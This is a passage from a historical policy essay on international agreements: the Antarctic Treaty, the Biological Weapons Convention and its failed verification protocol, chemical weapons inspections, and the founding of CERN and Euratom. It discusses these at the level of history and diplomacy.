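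By October the United States had reversed its 1948 position. *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, part of the delegation's instructions, listed the seven claimants and the Soviet Union as essential parties. The United States was not to sign without them.

The Americans dropped their demand to exclude the Soviet Union because Soviet scientists were already in Antarctica. Argentina, Chile and Norway had refused to share the land in 1948, but they could accept the 1959 arrangement because it did not require them to share sovereignty. Australia probably had an extra reason to accept, since it could not evict the Soviet scientists and freezing claims at least prevented their stations from giving the Soviet Union title to the land.

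### What the twelve states signed

| | American draft, August 1948 | Antarctic Treaty, December 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial claims | Merged into joint sovereignty | Frozen |
| Members | The United States and seven claimants | Twelve states, including the Soviet Union; others may join |
| Government | A commission with full executive powers | None; the parties meet regularly |
| Decisions | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
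| Military activity | Defence measures allowed if the commission approved | Banned |
| Inspection | No provision | Any station, at any time |

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes but lets states use military personnel and equipment for research and other peaceful work. Navies and air forces ran much of the transport to the continent, so several countries could not have kept their stations running without this exception. Witnesses before a US Senate committee complained in 1960 that the exception would make cheating easier. In June 1960 a New Zealand newspaper editorial replied that the Americans themselves had insisted on it, against long Soviet resistance.

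Under Article IV, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Antarctic Treaty Text*, a state can join the treaty without giving up a territorial claim or a basis for making one, and without changing its position on other states' claims. Australia can still regard its sector as Australian, even though Russia denies that it is. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A Soviet station on Australian-claimed land therefore gave the Soviet Union no legal title, and tolerating it did not weaken Australia's claim.

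The Antarctic Treaty removed one reason for building bases, which was to strengthen a territorial claim by occupying the land. It did not settle who owns the territory. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) notes that the United States and Russia still maintain a "basis of claim".

Article V, which bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste, was not on the American list of essential provisions. Early in November 1959, Australia and Argentina proposed allowing non-military explosions after notice and consultation. Phleger told Washington in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* that the Soviet Union wanted a complete ban. Chile, New Zealand and Argentina itself also preferred a complete ban. The Soviet delegate argued that exceptions would undermine Article I and complicate inspection, because an inspector would have to judge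 whether an explosion was peaceful.

Article IX sets up regular meetings at which the parties adopt further measures. The states with a vote, known as consultative parties, decide by consensus, which in practice means that nobody formally objects. Argentina therefore cannot be outvoted on land it considers its own, as it could have been in 1948. The Americans hoped to give the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction over disputes, but the final text sends a dispute there only if all the states involved agree.

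### Why the parties could accept inspection

The Soviet government had resisted foreign inspectors at home in 1946, but it raised no serious objection to them in Antarctica. By April 1959, the Soviets and the Americans were ready to drop any limit on the number of observers. President Eisenhower had predicted "a very tough inspection problem" a year earlier, but he was thinking of a joint administration, which the states never created.

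Inspections in Antarctica posed little risk to security because an observer could learn very little that would help plan an attack. Inspectors would see huts, instruments and supply dumps thousands of miles from any Soviet city or missile site, and most of the scientific results were meant for publication anyway. The states also had no Antarctic weapons to destroy, so they did not have to argue over who should disarm first. All of them could accept the same duties on the same day, and a state that later discovered a violation would not have given up any weapons there in the meantime.

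In 1948 the US Joint Chiefs insisted that an Antarctic settlement must not set a precedent for the Arctic, which was closer to home for both governments. State Department officials thought the Soviet Union would be just as anxious to avoid such a precedent. In 1958 Burke was still worried that the Soviets might propose the same scheme for other parts of the world. The two governments' acceptance of inspectors in Antarctica is therefore weak evidence that either would have admitted them to places it considered vital.

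Antarctic science also had some military value. In an April 1948 letter conveying the military's view, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal wrote that the region's chief value lay in science and meteorology, both of which had "very great military import" (*The Secretary of Defense (Forrestal) to the Secretary of State*, 1948). An inspector can more easily confirm that a station has no missiles than determine how its owner will use the weather data.

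### Did the treaty work only because the stakes were low?

Plenty of evidence supports this objection. Forrestal's letter described the Antarctic's strategic value at the time as small, and the 1957 draft policy gave it "little or no present economic value". The one valuable industry, whaling, was at sea, and the diplomats left it alone. American officials told France in 1948 that their plan should not cover whaling, and the 1959 treaty preserves states' existing rights on the high seas.

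But the stakes were just as low in 1948, and national pride still led most of the claimants to refuse a plan to share land that nobody could farm or mine. Low stakes made agreement possible, but the states also needed a text that let them keep their claims. They did not assume the land would stay worthless. Dulles compared it to Alaska, which nobody had thought much of when the United States bought it.

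William Westermeyer wrote in a 1983 study that states had "only dimly recognized" Antarctica's resource potential when they made the treaty. By 1983 there was indirect evidence of oil, possibly in large amounts, though nobody had found any. Oil was much harder than science to reconcile with the treaty's freeze on territorial claims, because somebody has to license extraction and collect the royalties, while countries can share weather readings without agreeing who owns the ground.

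The consultative parties negotiated rules for mining and adopted them in 1988. The preamble of the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* required an arrangement acceptable both to states with claims and to states that rejected them. The convention never entered into force because it needed the claimants' ratification, and in 1989 Australia and France opposed it and argued for a ban on mining instead.

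The parties then signed the Madrid Protocol on environmental protection on 4 October 1991, and it took effect in 1998. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013), it makes Antarctica a "natural reserve, devoted to peace and science" and prohibits all activities related to mineral resources. Scientific research on minerals is exempt. From 2048 any consultative party can call for a conference to review the protocol.

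The treaty survived a rise in the stakes, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But the rise was limited. No company was pumping Antarctic oil, most of the continent lay under thick ice, and a ban cost governments only possible future income. A ban also suited the frozen territorial claims better than licensing did, because it let governments avoid deciding who would own the mines.

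Krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, are a harder test because fishing fleets already make money from them. A separate commission, created by a later convention on marine life, regulates the catch. Daily Maverick (2026), a South African newspaper, reported that several parties complained at the 2025 treaty meeting that a conservation measure had lapsed after China and Russia blocked it. They said this led to the highest krill catch in the region for decades. Restraint would have cost some members money straight away, and the parties failed to keep even an existing rule in force.

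### Deadlock over new members

The treaty's 29 voting parties are the twelve original signatories and seventeen states that gained voting status later. To gain it, a state must show that it does substantial scientific research in Antarctica, be bound by the Madrid Protocol and get the consent of every existing voting party. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, argues that the consent requirement lets the parties apply the research requirement more or less strictly for political reasons.

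Belarus applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Belarus's support for Russia made its admission very difficult, since Ukraine has a vote. Russia and China questioned whether Canada did enough research in Antarctica. Their doubt has some basis, because Canada has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure and no fully developed national programme. But Ferrada finds that the two applications became linked, so opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely. The official report of the 2024 annual meeting cited "current political circumstances" as a reason for the lack of agreement on Belarus, the first open mention of this kind.

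In May 2026 the parties met in Hiroshima and again admitted nobody. Türkiye's request also failed, despite strong support, and procedural problems delayed Colombia's until 2027. *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that China and Russia also opposed special protection for emperor penguins, though an overwhelming majority supported it. *ATCM 2026* (ASOC, 2026), a statement from a coalition of environmental groups, called the pace of decisions "dangerously slow".

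The consensus rule blocks additions to the original bargain, but it also protects that bargain, because no majority can change the rules on claims or military bases against a member's will. Inspections do not require a vote. In January 2026, during the war in Ukraine, American observers inspected sites that included Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. The parties at the Hiroshima meeting welcomed their report, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

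## Why was the ban on biological weapons adopted but not enforced?

Governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention quickly, largely because few of them thought they were giving up anything useful. A ban on biological weapons has to cover laboratories and vaccine plants in the members' own cities, but the convention gives nobody the right to enter them. Governments could admit inspectors to Antarctica because there was little there to hide.

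### Why agreement came quickly

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production, and many of its members reserved the right to use them in retaliation. Diplomats in the 1960s usually discussed the two kinds of weapon together, but in July 1969 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. Armies had used gas on a large scale and still valued it, so a chemical ban would need an inspection system that nobody had yet worked out. Few armies had any use for biological weapons, and British officials thought states might give them up with weaker guarantees of compliance.

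Four months later President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would "renounce the use of any form of deadly biological weapons". *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American programme, points out that the timing was odd because the programme had only just succeeded after 25 years of effort. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years but kept its defensive research.

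One stated reason for ending the American programme was that biological weapons were unpredictable. Germs take days to make anyone ill, a change of wind can carry them back over the attacker's own troops, and sunlight kills many of them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons are cheap, so developing them further risked showing poorer countries how to threaten the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, favoured ending the programme.

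The United States had already renounced biological weapons and disarmed on its own, so nobody had to negotiate who should go first, the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan. The renunciation also explains why American officials could accept a treaty they knew they could not verify. If the Soviet Union cheated, it would gain a weapon that the Pentagon had just decided it did not need.

The Soviet Union at first opposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones, as did many non-aligned states, which feared that a chemical ban would never follow. Moscow changed its position in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers put forward identical drafts. These left out one of the stronger parts of the British draft, which would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate reports that a state had used biological weapons. The convention opened for signature in April 1972.

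### What the convention forbids, and who can complain

Article I forbids biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with weapons designed to deliver them. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and the article uses it instead of a list of banned germs. A laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a tonne of dried spores would be illegal. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the Geneva talks, explains that this approach has the advantage of automatically covering pathogens that nobody has discovered yet.

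The convention's drawback is that the same fermenter can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it. American planners in 1946 had tried to spare inspectors from judging intent by making any dangerous nuclear plant in national hands a violation. The convention's drafters kept the need to judge intent but didn't appoint anyone to do it.

A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. A permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation, even one into its own conduct. No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia complained about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members of the Council abstained.

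Members have also agreed since 1986 to exchange annual reports on topics such as their high-containment laboratories and biodefence work. These confidence-building measures are politically but not legally binding, and for decades fewer than half the members took part. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls verification the "elusive" missing layer of the system. It notes that each state has so far had to use its own resources to judge whether the others comply.

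### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain kept the treaty's official documents. Around the time it signed, in the early 1970s, the Soviet Union began greatly expanding its secret weapons programme, which worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Kanatjan Alibekov, its former first deputy chief, moved to the United States in 1992 and later estimated that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, with about as many again working elsewhere in the programme. These figures are one insider's estimate, but other defectors and later visits confirmed that the programme was vast. Alibekov recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation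 of biological weapons.

In April and May 1979, people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. In 1980 the United States asked for an explanation under the convention, and the Soviet government again blamed meat. Outside scientists could not settle the question, and some respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible.

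Meselson got permission to investigate on site in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his American and Russian colleagues worked from lists of the dead, interviews with survivors and relatives, and tissue samples that two local pathologists had kept since the autopsies. They plotted where each victim had lived and worked, then compared the map with weather records and reports of dead livestock.

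*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 77 patients, at least 66 of whom had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died farther south along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. The line matched a northerly wind that blew on 2 April, shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not have spread along the path of the wind. The paper concluded that an aerosol from the facility had caused the outbreak, and estimated that it might have contained less than a gram of spores.

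The reason the spores escaped is less certain. Alibekov told the American documentary programme PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He had not been there, but his account is consistent with the map.

The map proves that the facility handled anthrax in a form that could drift for miles, but defensive research also uses aerosols, so the map alone does not prove that the Soviet Union was making weapons. The better evidence for a weapons programme comes from defectors and from Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia. In 1992 Yeltsin said that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for Sverdlovsk. *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* (Ford, 2019), a speech by an American assistant secretary of state, recalls that Yeltsin also admitted the programme had continued throughout the Cold War. Even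 then, the general who headed Yeltsin's own committee on the chemical and biological treaties continued to doubt that the military site had caused the outbreak.

### Inspections by three governments

American and British experts had already seen part of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and in January 1991 the Soviet government let a joint team into four sites. The visitors saw large fermenters and chambers that looked suited to testing explosive devices, which their hosts said were for peaceful purposes. The team left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, but their hosts had not admitted it.

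In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on a fuller series of visits. Western teams went to several more Biopreparat sites, and Russian teams inspected American and British ones, including property of the drug company Pfizer. Visits to military facilities were supposed to follow, but the three governments never agreed on the terms. The process gradually ended in the mid-1990s without any Western inspector entering the main Russian military laboratories. The State Department still judges that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

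Both sides of the argument about verification later used these visits as evidence. Experienced inspectors had learned a great deal from a few days inside suspicious buildings. But a government determined to deny everything could keep doing so and close the most important sites to inspectors.

### The attempt to add verification

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was scientifically feasible. The experts met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, ranging from satellite images and declarations to sampling and continuous monitoring. They found that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could help distinguish permitted work from prohibited work. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995 under a body called the Ad Hoc Group. Its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a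 complete compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001.

His draft would have created a permanent international organisation with three main tools:

- **Declarations.** Each year, members would have to report their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other sites, such as some vaccine plants.
- **Visits.** Inspectors would make short, randomly chosen visits to declared sites to check that the reports were accurate. The host would decide how much they could see.
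- **Investigations.** A state that suspected a violation could request an investigation of an outbreak or of a particular facility. A facility investigation would need a majority vote in the organisation's executive council.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would fix it. He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because so much ordinary equipment can also make weapons and a cheat would not declare the incriminating site. He also said that it would put the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies at risk, and that it might weaken export controls, because some developing countries wanted to use the negotiations to challenge those controls.

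The American drug industry had lobbied hard against random visits. A bacterial strain or manufacturing process can be very valuable, and a visitor may be able to carry off the essential information in a small sample. The government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 journalists revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small production plant made from commercial parts, both for defensive studies. Declaring such projects would have been awkward, because other states could easily have mistaken them for weapons work.

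That December the Americans proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. Dando and Whitby (2025), two British specialists on the convention, relay an account in which the administration was divided over whether anything could improve confidence in compliance. They conclude that the administration did not seriously study alternatives. They also note that some states that had seemed to be slowing the negotiations became keen supporters of verification once the United States had refused. So the protocol might not have come into force even with American support.

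### Was imperfect inspection worth having?

Supporters of the protocol, who included most of America's allies, argued that it would make cheating harder and riskier, though they did not claim it would find every hidden laboratory. A state with a secret programme would have to file false declarations every year, keep them consistent with trade records and published research, and train staff at many sites to lie to visitors. Biopreparat had used large, well-known institutes as cover. Under the protocol, the Soviet Union would have had to declare many of them or explain why it had not.

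The Sverdlovsk outbreak suggests that investigations could have been even more valuable. Meselson's team established its cause thirteen years later, even though the hospital records were missing. Inspectors who arrived within weeks could have collected the same addresses and weather data, as well as fresh samples. The Soviet government might have refused to let them in, but other governments would have learned something from the refusal.

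After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq with far stronger powers than the protocol would have given, including a right to go anywhere. Iraq denied having had an offensive biological programme. The inspectors found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to culture bacteria, and that its hospitals could have used only a small part of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August, it also admitted that it had put them into weapons. Inspection therefore worked on a country that had just lost a war, but it took four years, and a defector helped to bring out the full account.

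The American objection was strongest against the claim that the protocol could certify compliance, because inspectors on random visits controlled by the host would have learned little about a site that a government wanted to hide. The objection was weaker against supporters' more modest claim, since the alternative in 2001 was no inspection at all. The risk to secrets was real, but governments had recently found a way to limit the same risk for chemicals.

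### How chemical weapons inspectors protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, uses a similar general purpose criterion. Members must also declare any chemical weapons they own and the industrial sites that handle certain listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch weapons being destroyed and routinely visit declared factories.

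A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The inspected state may get as little as twelve hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and it cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of all its members.

Rules known as managed access made inspections tolerable for armies and companies. A host may remove sensitive papers from view, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. It can limit chemical analysis to a test for banned substances, so that the inspectors do not learn what else is in the sample. In a large building, it may let them pick some rooms at random instead of opening them all. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has concealed does not violate the ban.

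| | Biological Weapons Convention | Draft protocol, 2001 | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual reports, politically binding | Compulsory for biodefence and certain sites | Compulsory for weapons and much of industry |
| Routine checks | None | Short random visits; host controls access | Inspections of declared sites |
| Checks on suspicion | Only through the Security Council | Facility investigation if the executive council approves | Challenge inspection unless three quarters of the council object |
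| Permanent staff | A support unit of about four | A new organisation | About 500 |

By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The inspections did not stop all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 but kept part of its arsenal and went on using chemical weapons, and Western governments concluded that Russia used a nerve agent in England in 2018. Nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria, so managed access has never been tested in the situation negotiators mainly designed it for. But OPCW investigators eventually gathered enough evidence to name Syria's air force as responsible for several attacks. There is no equivalent body that could have done this for biological weapons.

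### Why chemicals and not germs?

The ban was not enforced partly because compliance is technically hard to verify. Inspectors can check for chemical weapons by accounting for ingredients, since an army needs tonnes of nerve agent and making it takes large quantities of particular chemicals. NTI's *Creating a Verification Protocol* (2022) argues that this kind of accounting is infeasible for biology, where the materials are cheap, increasingly easy to get and essential to peaceful science. Because bacteria multiply, a state could also destroy all but one frozen vial of its stock before an inspection and grow the rest back within weeks.

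The contrast is not absolute, as the Iraqi growth medium shows. Two political differences probably mattered too. The chemical industry helped design the inspection rules and wanted its governments to join, partly because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out. Drug and biotechnology companies had no such incentive. The United States and the Soviet Union had also declared very large chemical arsenals by 1990, and each wanted proof that the other was destroying its weapons. Biological weapons supposedly no longer existed by 1975, so inspectors would have had no declared stocks to count.

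Inspections were harder to add to the biological weapons ban because it was already in force when negotiators tried to add them. The United States could reject the inspection protocol and still keep the prohibition. States that wanted a chemical weapons ban had to accept inspections because the same treaty contained both.

Biology has also advanced since 2001. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes lists of dangerous pathogens and visits to facilities as increasingly inadequate, given new biotechnology and AI. A verification system designed today would have to cover more than the sites in Tóth's draft.

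### Another attempt, 2022 to 2026

At the convention's ninth review conference in 2022, the United States said it was willing to discuss how to strengthen the treaty, and the members set up a working group. Its mandate covers "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures" (quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos 2024). The members hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025.

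On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) accepted that AI could not solve verification on its own. He thought the political signal mattered more than the technical proposal, because the United States had resisted verification for decades and Russia had called the idea "brilliant". But he warned in December that nothing had followed the speech.

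The United States submitted no working paper when the group met that month. It held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, and the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a veteran observer of the talks, notes that DiNanno mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The speakers also avoided a question about how to make such a system trustworthy.

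The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) interpreted DiNanno's presence more favourably, as a sign of high-level attention. The negotiations since then support the sceptics. In February 2026 the American delegation proposed limiting the discussion of verification to Articles I and II, which ban having biological weapons and require the destruction of any that exist. Many other delegations wanted wider coverage, and some wanted to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation. In August the Americans again raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

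In the long-running dispute over Article X, developing countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse a sale. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) found that controls on these transfers remained deeply contested in August. To keep the support of both groups, negotiators have been drafting plans for a scientific advisory body and an international cooperation body in parallel, with matching provisions.

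By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*. The figure overstates how close they are to a deal, because the group works by consensus and no paragraph is final until everyone accepts the whole text. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. The package would have the next review conference set up another working group to discuss possible verification measures, but it would not create an inspectorate.

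The current group has its last scheduled session on 7–11 December 2026, and the members meet the following week to set dates for the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie, who writes the daily reports on the talks, considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice because its remit would cover investigations of alleged attacks. The group's Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, wants the 2027 conference to be able to put some of the decisions into effect at once. Otherwise they might have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

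## Why did European states pool particle physics at CERN?

The UN atomic talks of 1946 produced no treaty, but a group of physicists learned there how to work with diplomats. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) traces the laboratory back to private conversations among scientists who had gone to the UN commission as experts. Lew Kowarski was one of the first participants and later joined CERN's senior staff. Oppenheimer also took part.

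European physicists wanted accelerators, machines that smash particles into a target at very high speeds, to study what comes out. In 1947 a new type of accelerator in California began to produce discoveries that no European laboratory could match. Reaching higher energies required bigger and more expensive machines, and by about 1950 no European government seemed willing to pay for one alone. Meanwhile, politicians were looking for joint projects that would make European unity visible.

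The two groups met at a cultural conference in Lausanne in December 1949. Raoul Dautry, the head of France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie, who proposed a European research institution with more money than any national laboratory. De Broglie did not mention nuclear physics. Kowarski explains that atomic energy made governments willing to spend, but also secretive and inclined to work alone. The scientists therefore settled on high-energy particle physics, which was close enough to atomic energy to benefit national programmes but did not involve uranium fission.

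### Why the Americans wanted a laboratory without a reactor

Isidor Rabi, a Columbia University physicist, was in the American delegation when UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation, met in Florence in June 1950. He won approval for a resolution encouraging regional research centres in fields too expensive for any one country. The resolution came with no substantial funding, but Rabi spoke with the State Department's authorisation. European scientists had worried that the United States would obstruct a nuclear laboratory on the continent, and they took his speech as a sign that it would not.

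*I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige, 2004) describes what the United States stood to gain. John Krige, a historian who had helped write CERN's official history, emphasizes West Germany most. Washington wanted the country to recover but also to be tied into European institutions. An occupation law of 1946 had banned German work on reactors and applied nuclear physics, and in 1948 the American military government refused physicists in Göttingen even a modest accelerator. Rabi named West Germany as a possible member of the new laboratory, where its physicists could regain their standing while doing only non-military research.

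American officials also believed that their country was better at applying discoveries than at making them, and that it relied on basic research from Europe. President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, which was drawing American physicists into weapons work, so it was useful to have Europeans doing unclassified research. A State Department report of May 1950, from a panel that included Rabi, added that conversations between scientists would help Americans judge the ability of foreign scientists, including Soviet ones.

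Rabi's model was Brookhaven, a laboratory on Long Island that nine universities had founded together. Brookhaven was about to start up a reactor, and French scientists wanted one for Europe. Rabi firmly opposed this because he expected each government to put its own nuclear programme, and its private dealings with Washington, ahead of any shared one. In a later exchange of letters, Krige (2005), in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, added that a reactor would have shut Germany out.

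He was replying partly to Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN, who thought the article gave Rabi too much credit. Schopper (2005), in *Cern's Early History Revisited*, argued that the Florence declaration essentially summed up earlier European efforts. The dates support Schopper, since the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi and his group in Rome were studying the energy and cost of possible machines in 1949, and Rabi talked to Amaldi before drafting the resolution. But this does not undermine Krige's main point, about why the United States endorsed the laboratory and what it wanted left out.

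### Small commitments first

Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's natural sciences department, picked expert consultants in a personal capacity instead of asking governments to appoint representatives, so a detailed plan existed before any government had to take a position. The consultants proposed an accelerator "second to none in the world" and a smaller, conventional one that would let experiments start early. They also suggested beginning with a provisional organisation, which would spend at most $250,000 on designs and give the drawings to every member.

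UNESCO invited all its European members to a conference in Paris in December 1951, but those in Eastern Europe did not respond. Eleven governments signed the provisional agreement in 1952. West Germany promised $35,000 and Norway $5,000, while Denmark lent Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. Because the sums were small, the necessary ratifications arrived within three months.

Some experts wanted to build the laboratory around an existing national centre, most likely Bohr's. In October 1952 the provisional council instead chose a new site at Geneva over Copenhagen, Arnhem and a site near Paris. Some local politicians objected, and the canton held a referendum in which more than 70 per cent voted to let CERN come.

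Britain needed a shared laboratory less than the other states did because it was already building large accelerators at Liverpool and Birmingham. It took part as an observer and contributed a "gift" instead of a subscription. In October 1952 a minister told Parliament that the government sympathised with the project but had not decided whether to join (Hansard, 1952). By then physicists at Brookhaven had discovered strong focusing, a way of arranging magnets to keep the beam narrow, and CERN's planners were using it to design a machine two or three times as powerful as the minimum they had first agreed on. The prospect of a more powerful machine probably made staying out less attractive. Amaldi visited London in December, and in January 1953 Sir Ben Lockspeiser, the head of Britain's government research department, took a leading part in drafting the permanent convention. Britain signed it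 on 1 July and was the first country to ratify it.

The convention could take effect only after at least seven states, including Switzerland, had ratified it and their shares covered 75 per cent of the budget. Seven states had ratified by mid-July 1954, but their shares came to less than 45 per cent. France and West Germany deposited their ratifications on 29 September, and CERN legally came into existence that day. Its staff of 120 were already at work, and contractors had started digging at Geneva in May. If ratification had failed, the governments would have wasted most of the money they had spent.

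### How the rules let CERN build

Because Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* obliges CERN to publish its results, the governments did not have to bargain over who would own them. Article III lets a state withhold information if it thinks releasing it would harm its security, so joining did not oblige any state to open its national laboratories to the other members.

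Each state pays in proportion to its net national income, averaged over three years, and the council revises the scale every three years. The 1953 text capped any member's share of the basic programme at 25 per cent. Kowarski reprints the first scale:

| Members | Share of contributions, 1955–56 | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23.84% | 1 |
| France | 23.84% | 1 |
| West Germany | 17.70% | 1 |
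| Italy | 10.20% | 1 |
| The other eight together | 24.42% | 8 |

The eight smaller members paid less than a quarter of the money but held two thirds of the votes, enough to appoint or dismiss the director. A simple majority could adopt the budget under the original convention. The large states accepted this partly because the income formula stopped the small ones from shifting costs on to them, and because no member had to pay for activities beyond the basic programme. In 1971, when CERN was preparing to build a much larger accelerator, an amendment raised the threshold for budgets to two thirds of the members voting. In practice the council has tried to get as close to unanimity as it can, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

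Majority voting prevented one reluctant government from stopping construction. A member that falls too far behind with its payments loses its vote, and the others can expel it. No member could give notice to leave in the first seven years, roughly the time the planners expected construction to take. Admitting new members and amending the convention still require every member's consent.

The council also controlled the work. Members paid mainly in Swiss francs, so CERN could invite competing bids and buy what its engineers wanted, whereas ITER's members contribute mostly manufactured parts. The staff worked for CERN and could not take instructions from any government. They finished the large accelerator in November 1959, ahead of a similar one at Brookhaven.

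### Was particle physics strategic?

CERN's members gave up money, some freedom to leave and, over time, some of their national programmes. France, Britain and West Germany all opened sizeable accelerators in the decade after 1954, but Britain shut its last big particle physics machines in the 1970s as it concentrated its spending on CERN. No member had to give up weapons, secrets or a market, since nobody was selling what CERN produced.

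Some people cite CERN as proof that states can share a strategic technology, and some of them have borrowed its name for AI projects. They are right on one point, which is that the governments that founded CERN could not be sure a big accelerator would have no military value. Around 1950 particle physics had not yet separated from nuclear research, and Krige writes that the word "physics" brought bombs, reactors and state secrets to mind. The governments also agreed to work with West Germany less than ten years after the war.

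The founders dealt with this uncertainty by moving the project away from anything strategic. They left out the reactor because they thought governments would not share one, and they wrote the ban on military work into the convention. Recent enemies did share an expensive laboratory, but the judgement of Rabi and his colleagues in 1950 suggests they would not have shared strategic technology. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay on the history of science, calls the laboratory "the foundational myth of European science diplomacy".

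West Germany was the only member for which CERN acted even partly as a control. The laboratory channelled West German physicists into peaceful research, but the occupying powers had already imposed much tighter limits, so the Germans gained from joining.

### Euratom and the pull of national industry

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which were then building the Common Market, tried to share work on nuclear reactors. In March 1957 they signed the treaty creating Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. On paper, Euratom resembled the authority that American planners had designed in 1946. It would own the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil industry, an agency would have first claim on members' ores, and inspectors would check that nobody diverted civil material.

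Euratom's ownership of fissile material was largely nominal, because the companies and governments that held the material kept an unlimited right to use it. Neither the ownership nor the inspections covered material for defence, which suited France, then working on its own bomb. Euratom did set up a joint research centre, with its main site at Ispra in Italy. But France favoured its own gas-cooled reactors, German companies turned to American designs, and each government wanted the contracts for its own industry. By the late 1960s the six member states could no longer agree on a multi-year research programme and were funding the centre one year at a time.

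Euratom partly succeeded, because its inspections became established and continue today. Its members accepted checks on their civil nuclear material much more readily than they pooled their reactor industries.

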